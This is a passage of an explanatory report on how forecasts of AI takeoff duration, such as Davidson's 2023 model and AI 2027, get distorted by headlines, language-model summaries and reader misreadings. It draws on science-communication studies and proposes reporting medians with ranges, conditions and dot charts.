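The percentages don't apply to AI forecasts, which are about a different subject and often reach the public without a university press office. The more general point that exaggeration often starts close to the source fits several of the cases above, such as the promotional text for Davidson's podcast interview and the AI Futures Project's title in November 2026. It fits the newspaper stories of January 2026 less well, because journalists compared two figures that were each correct, and better wording in either original might not have stopped them.

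### Language models that broaden the claim

People now also learn about research from language models. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They looked for conclusions that applied to a whole category instead of a specified group, used the present tense instead of the past, or recommended an action instead of describing a result. Changing "the model's median was 2.9 years" to "takeoff lasts three years" would be such an error.

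Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries did.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also asked for no inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they didn't test this.

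Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with summaries of the same full articles by medical experts. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles, while the models' were. Peters and Chin-Yee write that the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalizations than the experts', but that figure is an odds ratio, 4.85. If, hypothetically, 40% of the experts' summaries contained one, that ratio would mean 76% of the models' summaries did, which is less than twice as many. They also describe LLaMA's summaries of abstracts as 39 times as likely to generalize as the originals, although when the model was simply asked for a summary, 89 summaries and 20 originals did so.

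Utrecht University's own announcement, the kind of press release that Sumner and colleagues studied, went further. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* begins by reporting that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That is the highest figure for any model and prompt, 93 summaries minus 20 abstracts in the last row of the table. It counts conclusions that were broader than the original, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess whether the original evidence would have supported them.

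### Newer models err in both directions

Those models are now well out of date, and later evidence is more mixed. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports, and had another model judge whether the original or the new version expressed more certainty. They checked this judge against 129 people on 240 pairs of texts. It matched the average human answer better than a typical person did, but people agreed with each other only weakly, which means many of the differences must be subtle.

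When Belem and colleagues asked for a version in the style of the New York Times, the largest models they tested changed the certainty of about half to two-thirds of the scientific sentences:

| Model | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |

Most of the models in the main tests raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but GPT-5.4 lowered it more often than it raised it. Someone who knew only that "language models overstate findings" would wrongly expect GPT-5.4 to raise certainty more often. By the same measure, journalists had changed the certainty of 24% of these findings in their own stories. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the journalists had more context and different aims.

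Adding a third instruction, which explicitly told the models to preserve certainty, roughly balanced the two kinds of error, but the models still changed the certainty of about 40% of the sentences. The evidence on randomness conflicts. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, models generalized less often at the least random setting, while in Belem and colleagues' tests, removing randomness led to more changes in certainty.

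Belem and colleagues also had models paraphrase their own output repeatedly, much as a forecast is reworded when it passes from a report to a blog to a newsletter. With scientific sentences, most of the change happened in the first paraphrase. With radiology reports, the change accumulated: Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The radiology reports contained about three times as many words expressing uncertainty, so paraphrasing could remove more of them. Takeoff reports also contain many such words, so the change could plausibly accumulate there too, though the study did not test this.

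Language models can also make claims weaker than the original, depending on the request. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that appeared before ChatGPT, so that the paragraphs would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the claims and retracted another 8%. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12% and retracted almost none.

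Two doctoral students checked GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers. Most of the retractions were justified because the authors had overstated something, but a careful reader would have learned nothing new from most of the added qualifications. Other AI models acting as reviewers scored the qualified versions higher, while human readers in a small test found them harder to read. When Liao and colleagues asked the same models only to polish the text, the models added almost no qualifications.

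A model may include too few caveats when a journalist asks it for a news version of a report, and too many when a forecaster asks it to make a report safe from criticism. Useless caveats make it harder for readers to find the one condition that changes the estimate.

The latest models also exaggerate how much earlier research has covered. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic whether anyone had already studied each of 40 new research questions. The models made 43 claims that a particular paper had studied almost exactly the same question, and 34 of these claims were wrong. But when Zyskind gave the models the same papers to check separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims.

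This suggests that a model summarizing a forecast could catch many of its own errors if someone asked it to compare each claim with the original in a new session. Zyskind tested descriptions of what papers had studied, not medians or conditions, so the success rate for forecasts could be quite different.

### How broadly readers take a plain statement

Readers can take a sentence to claim more than its author meant, even when it is quoted exactly. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Each conclusion had three versions: a plain one such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", one in the past tense, and one with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely the conclusion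 applied and how credible it was.

As Peters and colleagues had predicted, laypeople thought the plain statements applied more widely than most of the scientists did, and found them more credible. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave even higher ratings than the laypeople, although the researchers had predicted that language models would give lower ones.

A scientist who leaves out a caveat may therefore be relying on readers to infer it, which only other scientists will do. Forecasters could easily make the same mistake. A modeler who writes "takeoff takes about three years" knows that this is one model's median, and colleagues will probably assume so too, but other readers may take it as a fact about AI. The comparison is imperfect because these 18 conclusions came from psychological and medical research on people, and readers may be more skeptical of any statement about the future.

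### What "likely" means to people

Many forecasters express probabilities in words instead of numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines each word as a fixed range of probabilities. For example, "very likely" means above 90% and "unlikely" means below 33%.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes an experiment that Budescu and three colleagues published in 2014. They asked people in 24 countries, in 17 languages, what probability each of eight sentences from IPCC reports was meant to convey, and collected almost 11,000 valid responses.

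In every country, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They took "very likely" to mean less probable than the IPCC meant, and "very unlikely" to mean more probable. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% of the interpretations matched the IPCC's definitions.

Budescu and his colleagues had given these participants the IPCC's table of definitions. A second group saw the numbers inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". FERN reports that the share of matching interpretations rose to 40% in this group. The numbers helped in every language, but most answers still fell outside the stated range. Some participants may have given their own opinion about the climate instead of the meaning of the sentence.

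Budescu also proposed changing the IPCC's definitions to fit how people use the words. About 40% of interpretations in the Australian and British samples would match definitions based on ordinary usage, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. The IPCC's range for "very likely" is narrower and more extreme than most people's.

This result probably transfers well to AI, where forecasters write "likely" without a shared table of definitions. But the pull toward 50% matters less for a probability already near the middle. A reader who reads Davidson and Houlden's 60% as 55% has lost little. The pull would matter more in the tails of a takeoff forecast, such as the 10% chance Davidson gave in January 2023 to a takeoff of under three months. If he had called this "very unlikely", Budescu's results suggest that many readers would have put it well above 10%.

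### A probability mistaken for an amount

Readers can also confuse two kinds of percentage in a forecast. A poll gives a candidate's expected share of the vote, while an election forecast gives the candidate's chance of winning, which is usually much further from 50%. Suppose a forecaster expects a candidate to get 52% of a two-way vote, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. That is one standard error above the 50% needed to win, so the candidate's chance of winning is about 84%. A reader who mistakes the 84% for a vote share would expect a landslide.

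Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, found in experiments that probabilistic election forecasts make people more certain of the outcome, confuse many of them, and reduce turnout. According to Pew Research Center, the forecasts give the impression that a candidate will win "more decisively". Before the 2016 US presidential election, forecasts gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning. Many people took her victory as guaranteed, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Probabilistic Forecasting Can Mislead Voters About Certainty of Election Outcomes*.

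Readers of AI forecasts could also confuse probabilities with amounts. Davidson and Houlden gave a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in one year. A reader who took the 60% as the size of the speed-up would expect only 1.6 years of progress. Similarly, a reader could take METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic to mean an 80% chance that AI caused it. Westwood and colleagues' results make such mistakes plausible but don't show how common they are. The effect on turnout has no clear counterpart, since a forecast of fast takeoff could make people either give up on preparing or prepare sooner.

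Readers of hurricane forecasts can also misread a range. The US National Hurricane Center publishes a map with a cone that widens along the storm's expected path, traditionally sized so that the storm's center stays inside about two-thirds of the time. Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007) found that some people in Florida during the 2004 hurricane season focused on the line down the middle and underestimated the danger to places elsewhere in the cone, much as a reader might remember a median and forget its interval.

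People also mistake the cone for a picture of the storm. In an experiment by Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), participants who saw a cone were more likely to think that the hurricane would grow than those who saw a set of possible tracks. That mistake depends on the map, so a written range such as "0.8 to 12.5 years" wouldn't cause it. But the belief that nothing can happen outside the range could easily carry over, even though an 80% interval leaves a one-in-five chance that the outcome will fall outside it.

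### How a condition became "business as usual"

Climate research also has a well-known example of people treating a conditional result as a forecast. RCP8.5 is a scenario with very high greenhouse gas emissions throughout this century, one of four that climate modelers adopted so they could compare results. A result based on it has the form "if emissions follow this path, the sea will rise by this much". But scientists, journalists and policymakers often called the scenario "business as usual", which implies that emissions will follow that path unless someone acts.

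In January 2020, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote in *Nature* that people should stop presenting the worst-case emissions scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. They said RCP8.5 was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and that reaching it would generally require about five times as much coal use by the end of the century.

Later that year, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended RCP8.5 in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 had been within 1% of the scenario's, and argued that it was also the best match for existing policies up to mid-century. Both sides could be partly right, because a scenario can match emissions up to 2050 and still be implausible for 2100. A study of flooding in 2040 might therefore need to describe the scenario differently from a study of sea level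 in 2100.

Takeoff forecasts are open to the same mistake. Many assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and a writer could easily shorten this to "on the current path" or "by default". The new phrase sounds equivalent but also implies that a slowdown is unlikely. People could at least compare RCP8.5 with measured emissions, but there is no such data for a takeoff that hasn't started, so a misleading label could last longer.

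### 2047 or 2116

The wording of a question can change a forecast before anyone retells it. In fall 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers to two questions that sound almost the same:

| Question | Number of answers | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
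| When could machines do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers? | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| When could machines do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers? | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

These dates are now a historical record of what researchers expected three years ago. The 50% date for machines being able to do every occupation is 69 years later than the one for every task, even though an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

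The same pattern appeared in the group's first survey, in 2016. The date for all tasks was 2061, while *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives 122 years for all occupations, or about 2138.

Grace and colleagues don't know the reason but offer several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then named one that machines would take over last. Some may not have thought of physical work until they read "occupation". Some may also have answered when machines *would* replace people, although both questions asked when machines *could*.

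The 69-year gap between the two dates probably comes mostly from how people understood the questions. A reader might mistake it for a takeoff duration and conclude that AI will need 69 years to go from doing all tasks to doing all jobs.

Will Henshall's *When Might AI Outsmart Us?* (TIME, January 2024) reports a 50% chance by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027 but never mentions 2116, although the abstract of the survey report gives both 2047 and 2116. The article is otherwise careful. It quotes the definition of the milestone, gives the previous year's results, and explains that 10% of the experts expected even odds by 2030 while 18% expected to wait until after 2100. However, it leaves out the assumption about scientific disruption. A reader would learn that experts disagree widely, but not that the same group's answer could move by most of a century when the question changed from tasks to occupations.

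Grace and colleagues tested another difference in wording. They asked half of the respondents for the year by which a milestone had a given probability, such as 50%, and the other half for its probability within a given number of years, such as 20. The 50% date for machines that can do every task was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. They don't know which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so they weighted the two equally to get a combined 50% date of 2047.

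This is some of the most relevant evidence for takeoff estimates because it comes from AI researchers making forecasts about AI. Davidson's forecasts from January and June 2023 used the two formats and barely differed, perhaps because he was working from a model and had thought about the question for months. People who answer a survey in a few minutes may be much more sensitive to the wording, so anyone comparing surveys of takeoff durations should first check that the questions were worded the same way.

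### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Researchers and journalists often leave out ranges because they expect ranges to reduce readers' trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this expectation in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

In the first experiment, some participants read only that about 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other participants read similar texts about tigers in India or global temperatures. Trust in the number was rated, on average, 4.5 when no uncertainty was mentioned, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal caveat. The difference between 4.5 and 4.3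 could be due to chance.

Across the four online experiments, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and the sentence reduced it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people or organization behind the number. On the BBC website, readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range from 3.7% to 4.1% noticed the uncertainty but didn't trust the figure significantly less.

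A later experiment on statistics about COVID-19 gave similar results. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) studied 10,519 people and found that giving a range may slightly reduce trust in the number but doesn't affect trust in its source. Earlier research on environmental health risks was less reassuring. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that 25% to 49% of participants in those studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

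Most of these ranges were much narrower than those for takeoff, but one was nearly as wide. In their third experiment, van der Bles and colleagues told some of their roughly 1,200 participants that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. The top of that range is almost 13 times the bottom, compared with about 16 times for Davidson's 80% interval. Trust in the number didn't fall significantly when people saw both the estimate and the range, but it did when they saw only the range, or the estimate followed by "±99,000". This is a reason to report a takeoff median together with both ends of its range.

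Adding "estimated" to the figure 116,000 didn't make readers think it was any less certain, so "an estimated three years" probably doesn't warn anyone about the range.

All of these experiments concerned facts about the past or present, and people may react differently to forecasts. They might accept a wide range more readily because they expect the future to be uncertain, or they might conclude that a forecaster who gives 0.8 to 12.5 years knows nothing useful. They may also not notice how wide the range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, people's sense of how uncertain it was barely changed. They seem to have noticed the range without judging its size, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with.

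## How modelers could report a takeoff duration

Modelers can't control how other people repeat their estimates, but they choose the first sentence, the first chart and the number that appears when a website loads. Better choices could have prevented several of the errors in the coverage of Davidson's model and *AI 2027*. However, a sentence with a range and a condition is longer than "three years", and some people will find it less helpful.

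### The median and both ends of the range

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that one number can't summarize forecasts as uncertain as these. He writes about arrival dates, but durations have the same problem. His main example is Kokotajlo's forecast at the time for AI as good as top human experts. The most likely year was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was four years away, with a 10% chance of arrival in less than one year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25.

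Ord thinks almost everyone would take "4 years" to mean roughly three to five. He offers no survey to support this, but some people read hurricane maps in a similar way. He would rather a policymaker conclude that the forecaster has no idea, that it could be next year or six presidential terms away, and that there is a one-in-five chance it falls outside even that range. He admits that "no idea" understates how informative the forecast is.

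In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Broad timelines*, one reader said he had told friends that arrival "could well be between 2030 and 2040", and most people found this "pathetically vague". Ord replied that he didn't yet know the best answer, but suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Another participant proposed giving the median and the two quartiles, because Americans already read college admission scores that way. The first reader thought three numbers would confuse more than 90% of people.

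For Davidson's model, the quartiles would be about 1.4 and 6 years. That range is narrower than 0.8 to 12.5 years, but a modeler who used it would have to explain that half of the simulated takeoffs fall outside it.

The safest choice seems to be the median with both ends of the 80% interval next to it. In van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, giving both ends of an estimate's range reduced trust only slightly. Position probably matters too. While designing a phone display for uncertain bus arrivals, with informal feedback from 24 people, Kay, Kola and colleagues concluded that people ignore the probabilities when a single time is too prominent (*When (ish) is My Bus?*, 2016). They therefore printed the time on top of the probability curve instead of at the edge of the screen, but did not test that conclusion in their main experiment. The equivalent in a written report is to put the range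 in the same sentence as the median.

Newspapers may still cut the range. A modeler who included it has lost nothing, though, and a careful journalist will find it.

The mode is harder to defend as a headline figure. An *AI 2027* author wrote in the same discussion that basing a scenario on the mode is fine if it lies roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers are open about using it. The mode of the curve fitted to Davidson's results would narrowly fail that test, because it falls at the 14th percentile.

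### Chances and conditions

A modeler can report the chance that takeoff will be shorter than a set length, instead of reporting a number of years. Interpolating between Davidson's published percentiles gives about a 15% chance of less than one year, 50% of less than three and 85% of less than ten. Readers are unlikely to mistake these probabilities for a minimum or maximum duration.

They are also easier to use. Suppose a government needs 18 months to pass a law once AI reaches the 20% level. In Davidson's model, there is about a 27% chance that takeoff will be over by then, which a reader couldn't work out from the median alone. Ord does the same for dates by dividing Kokotajlo's forecast into US presidential terms, with 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later.

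The modeler chooses the thresholds, though, and a reader with a different deadline needs others. The modeler can solve this by also publishing a full set of percentiles, as the *Monte Carlo analysis* page does. Readers can also mistake percentages for amounts, as when they take a candidate's chance of winning an election for a share of the vote. And when Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for probabilities instead of years, the answers changed a lot. A simulation avoids this inconsistency because the probabilities and the years come from the same runs.

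Modelers should state the condition on a takeoff duration in the same sentence as the number. In the copy of Davidson's report on Open Philanthropy's website, the requirement that full automation arrive by 2100 is in a footnote to a column heading, so anyone who copies the table without its notes leaves out that requirement.

A modeler could also remove the "if" by counting the futures in which the condition fails. Full automation arrives before 2100 in 89% of Davidson's simulated runs. Out of 100 runs, then:

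- takeoff lasts less than one year in about 13;
- it lasts one to three years in 32;
- it lasts three to ten years in 31;
- it lasts more than ten years in 13;
- AI doesn't reach full automation by 2100 in 11.

This version has no condition for people to leave out when they cite it, but it mixes a duration with a timeline. If Davidson came to think that full automation by 2100 was less likely, the first four numbers would fall even though he had learned nothing about takeoff speed. The conditional version is better for comparing models, and the count is better for readers who will see only one estimate. To also remove the assumption that nobody makes an unusually large effort to slow AI down, the modeler would have to estimate how likely such an effort is.

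### Words for the two levels

Astral Codex Ten's blog review *Davidson on takeoff speeds* changed Davidson's "cognitive tasks" into "human jobs". Its writer had read the report closely, so more careful reading might not have prevented the change. Modelers could supply the everyday version themselves, for example "from AI that could take over a fifth of the world's mental work to AI that could take over all of it". "Mental work" is harder to confuse with jobs, and "could" shows that the phrase describes what AI can do, not how much it is used. The phrase leaves out the weighting by pay and the requirement that the switch be profitable within a year, so the full definition still has to appear somewhere. No experiment has tested whether such wording is more likely to be repeated accurately.

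More exact definitions also have drawbacks. Ord gave three examples of the change he wanted to forecast: AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, AI that had made half of people permanently unemployable, and AI that had doubled the pace of technological progress. A LessWrong reader of *Broad timelines* thought the first could plausibly come years after the other two, and would have forecast each one separately. Other readers asked which people counted toward the half made unemployable.

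When a reader on the other forum raised a similar objection, Ord answered that a precise milestone can focus attention on the wrong thing. If the milestone is AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, forecasters have to work out how hard the last few jobs are to automate, including those that people reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons. The difficulty of automating those last jobs may have little to do with how long the world has to prepare.

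Davidson's upper level of 100% has the same weakness, since the hardest tasks can determine when takeoff ends. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 99% because its model assumes that AI approaches full automation of AI research without ever reaching it. The title is a good example of how much a headline can include. It names the milestone, shows that the date comes from a simplified model and marks the year as approximate, but it is too short to include the range, the three deliberately conservative assumptions or the fact that building the model and writing it up took about 15 hours.

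One solution is to report several pairs of levels. The *Monte Carlo analysis* page gives a median of 2.9 years from 20% to 100% automation of the economy, 2.1 years for AI to go from doubling cognitive output to multiplying it by ten, and 2.4 years for growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20%. A modeler could say that the median is two to three years by most of these measures, which would reassure readers that the result doesn't depend entirely on the last few tasks. The longer figure for AI research, 4.3 years, would need its own sentence.

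### Whose number, and from which version

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published Lifland's model output and his own forecast side by side, with reasons for each adjustment. Readers can therefore dispute the model and his judgment separately. However, journalists can also choose between two numbers, and may pick the more dramatic one.

A forecaster can't express every doubt as an adjustment. In the same post, Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less for takeoff speeds than for timelines, and he didn't trust it much for timelines either. Modelers should put a statement like that next to the takeoff result.

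Few forecasters report whether their probabilities take other experts' views into account. If several forecasters who have all deferred to each other give similar numbers, a reader could mistake this for independent agreement. To avoid forecasters all copying each other, one participant in the forum discussion usually states probabilities close to the ones they would hold without deferring to other experts. Their full view, which included deference, was a bit wider and had a later median.

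Every figure also needs a date and a version. Without them, readers can't tell which of Davidson's medians is newer, the 2.9 years in his report or the 3.6 years in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. The AI Futures Project found that updating his model for this moves its date for full automation from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s, but didn't give a new takeoff duration. An article that quotes "about three years" today without the year 2023 is therefore presenting a result based on inputs known to be out of date.

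A website's default display deserves as much care as a headline, because many visitors never move a slider. The site for Davidson's model shows a single run on the page with the sliders. The results of the full simulation are on another page, which Epoch AI recommended as a good summary of the most plausible scenarios. Showing the spread of the simulation's results by default would keep visitors from mistaking the single run for the median, though the chart would update more slowly when they changed an input.

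Presenting a model as a tool for exploration doesn't stop people from quoting its defaults. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a later model of AI and the economy as a "sandbox" for trying out scenarios, and lists its limitations in the introduction. The AI Futures Project still summarized the model as predicting AGI in 2034 when given median inputs.

On the AI Futures Project's website, the label naming Lifland was in an explanation at the top left, which a screenshot of the chart could easily leave out. Putting the forecaster's name inside the chart would be safer, whichever inputs came first.

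When a forecast changes, the old and new figures should use the same statistic. The AI Futures Project's January 2026 correction did this with a table that separates the mode, the median and the median-parameter run, and also distinguishes model output from each forecaster's own view. The December announcement reported that the new model reached full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, but Lifland's own median had moved by only about two years, from 2030 to mid-2032, because he had never fully believed the old model. The table is too wide to read without scrolling, so a modeler should also give the main comparison in a sentence.

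### Charts that people can count

Kay and colleagues tested whether people understand probabilities better when they can count them. They showed 541 people, 90% of whom already used a bus-tracking app, four kinds of chart for a bus's arrival time: a smooth probability curve, 50 stripes, 20 dots and 100 dots. The dot charts were *quantile dot plots*, in which each dot represents an equal share of the probability, so dots pile up around the most likely times. Participants answered questions such as how likely the bus was to arrive within ten minutes.

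Answers varied least when the chart showed 20 dots. Their standard deviation was about 11 percentage points, which made them about 1.15 times as precise as answers based on the curve, an improvement of only one to three percentage points. A hundred dots were no better than the curve, perhaps because people stopped counting. People were also more confident with 20 dots, and their more confident answers tended to be slightly more accurate, which wasn't true of the other charts.

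People slightly overestimated the probabilities with every chart. Kay and colleagues suspected that the long upper tail of bus delays caused this. Takeoff durations also have a long upper tail.

Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, then tested how different displays of uncertainty affect decisions. People decided best with dot plots and nearly as well with charts of the cumulative probability. They did worse with written descriptions, and their results depended on which probability the text stated. A modeler who can print only text should therefore give more than one probability.

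Twenty dots also fit into an ordinary document. These are the takeoff durations from Davidson's simulation, assuming full automation by 2100:

| Length of takeoff | Out of 20 equally likely takeoffs |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | ●●● |
| 1 to 3 years | ●●●●●●● |
| 3 to 10 years | ●●●●●●● |
| More than 10 years | ●●● |

The rows cover unequal lengths of time, so this is a simplified version of the chart that Kay and colleagues tested. If the dots were on a time axis drawn to scale, someone willing to accept a 2-in-20 chance that takeoff is shorter than they planned for could count two dots from the left and plan for about 0.8 years.

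Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, compared animation with two static formats. They showed 288 people the amounts of chemicals in vials of seawater, using one format per person. *Error bars* showed the average and the range covering 95% of vials. *Violin plots* were wider where an amount was more common. The animation showed a new randomly drawn vial every 0.4 seconds. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, when people estimated how often a vial held more of one chemical than another.

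| Question | Correct answer | Animation | Violin plots | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B above A | 59% | 11 | 37 | 38 |
| B above A | 76% | 13 | 35 | 42 |
| B above A | 96% | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| B above A, when they rise and fall together | 85% | 10 | 63 | 60 |
| B above both A and C | 66% | 14 | 37 | 36 |

Part of the animation's advantage comes from how badly people did with the other charts. Someone who answered 50% every time would have beaten the average error-bar user on all five questions.

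For a single quantity, animation, violin plots and error bars were usually about equally good. But when amounts varied widely, people estimated the average less accurately from the animation, with an error of 9.6 parts per million, compared with 4.2 for violin plots and 2.1 for error bars. Takeoff durations vary widely, so animation looks like a poor way to show the typical duration.

An animation that marked the start and end of one simulated takeoff at a time could show how a takeoff's start and length are related, which two separate ranges can't. In Davidson's model, for example, if advanced AI is easy to build, it tends both to arrive early and to take off quickly. The animation might also discourage people from subtracting one median date from another.

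*HOPs, Skips, and Jumps to Silly Visualizations*, a post on the visualization blog Perceptual Edge, called the study "nonsense" and accused Hullman and colleagues of being naive about how people use charts in the real world. A practical objection is that the typical participant saw 89 frames per question, and few newspaper readers would watch that many. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data* (Kale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) found further benefits in two experiments, but these concerned trends, not the length of a single event.

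### One estimate at three lengths

"Three years from 20% to 100% automation" could become this headline:

> AI takeoff would last about 3 years, likely 1 to 12, one model suggests

"Would last" makes clear that the estimate is of a duration, not an arrival date. Rounding 0.8 and 12.5 to 1 and 12 lowers the range's probability from 80% to about 75%, which still justifies "likely".

A two-sentence summary has room for the levels and the condition:

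> Tom Davidson's 2023 model estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do a fifth of the world's mental work to being able to do all of it. Assuming AI can do all of it by 2100, the model gives about even odds that this takes three years or less, a one-in-ten chance that it takes less than ten months, and a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than twelve and a half years.

The first sentence includes the condition because it makes sense on its own and people could quote it alone. They may be less likely to quote the second sentence alone, because it makes little sense without the first.

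A short table can add Davidson's own view:

| | Model output | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | About 15% | About 25% |
| Less than 3 years | About 50% | 50% |
| More than 10 years | About 15% | 20% |
| Median | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% interval | 0.8 to 12.5 years | 0.3 to 20 years |
| Start | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by 2020 pay | Same |
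| End | AI could readily automate 100% | Same |
| Conditions | Full automation by 2100 | Same, and no unusually large effort to slow AI down |
| Source | 10,000 simulated runs, June 2023 | Model output adjusted by eye, June 2023 |

The three versions answer the six questions about a takeoff estimate to different degrees:

| Question | Headline | Two sentences | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which statistic? | Only "about" | Even odds | Median and three thresholds |
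| Between which levels? | No | In everyday words | In Davidson's terms |
| Under what condition? | Only hinted at by "would" | By 2100 | By 2100, and no large slowdown |
| With what range? | Rounded | Yes | Yes, for model and author |
| Whose view? | "One model" | Davidson's model | Model and author separately |
| Of what date? | No | 2023 | June 2023 |

Even the table leaves out what "readily" means and that the result falls to 1.7 years if advanced AI is much easier to build than Davidson assumed. The second omission is serious for readers who already believe it is that much easier. A modeler with room for one more row should use it for the input that changes the result most.

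### Whether people act on a wide range

Officials might treat "one to twelve years" as a reason to do nothing. Ord expects many ministers to hear about the uncertainty and pick whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider that outcome credible. He thinks waiting for the uncertainty to disappear is no better, because by then only blunt, last-minute responses will be left.

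He recommends hedging by preparing for early arrival more than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. But he also defends slow projects, such as writing a book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives about a one-in-five chance that AI will transform the world sooner, so most of the value of writing one remains.

Some who replied accepted his wide distribution but not his advice. One gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five, but still thought most people should focus on the short end. They argued that current efforts have more influence if AI arrives soon, and that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if it arrives late. Another thought people were hedging too little, because much research on the wider problems of advanced AI assumes there will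 be time to use the results. A well-reported distribution lets people debate plans without first agreeing on a date, though it isn't enough to settle what to do.

Some evidence suggests that probabilities help people make decisions. Kay and colleagues describe an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people decided whether to pay for salting roads before a possible frost. Those who saw probabilities along with the forecast made better decisions than those who saw the forecast alone. They also did better than people who were told the best decision, perhaps because a few unnecessary saltings made that advice look unreliable. But takeoff would happen only once, so people couldn't learn from their mistakes as they can with frequent frosts.

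Ord worries about a similar loss of trust in AI forecasts. If a year named in a forecast passes without incident, people may dismiss everyone associated with that forecast. He expected some of this in 2027.

The best argument against leading with a distribution is that a story reaches more people. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels more pressing than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to finish reading it. He acknowledged, though, that every added detail makes the story less likely to come true. The team wrote two endings for *AI 2027* partly so that readers wouldn't overestimate the team's confidence. But the endings split only after AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, so they show uncertainty about whether things go well and very little about how fast takeoff is.

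Modelers could present a takeoff duration as three short stories, one each for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Under Davidson's results, governments would have less than ten months in the first story, about three years in the second and more than twelve years in the third. Each story would need its percentile in the title, or readers might assume that all three were equally likely. However, three stories take much more work than one.

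### What people who cite a figure can check

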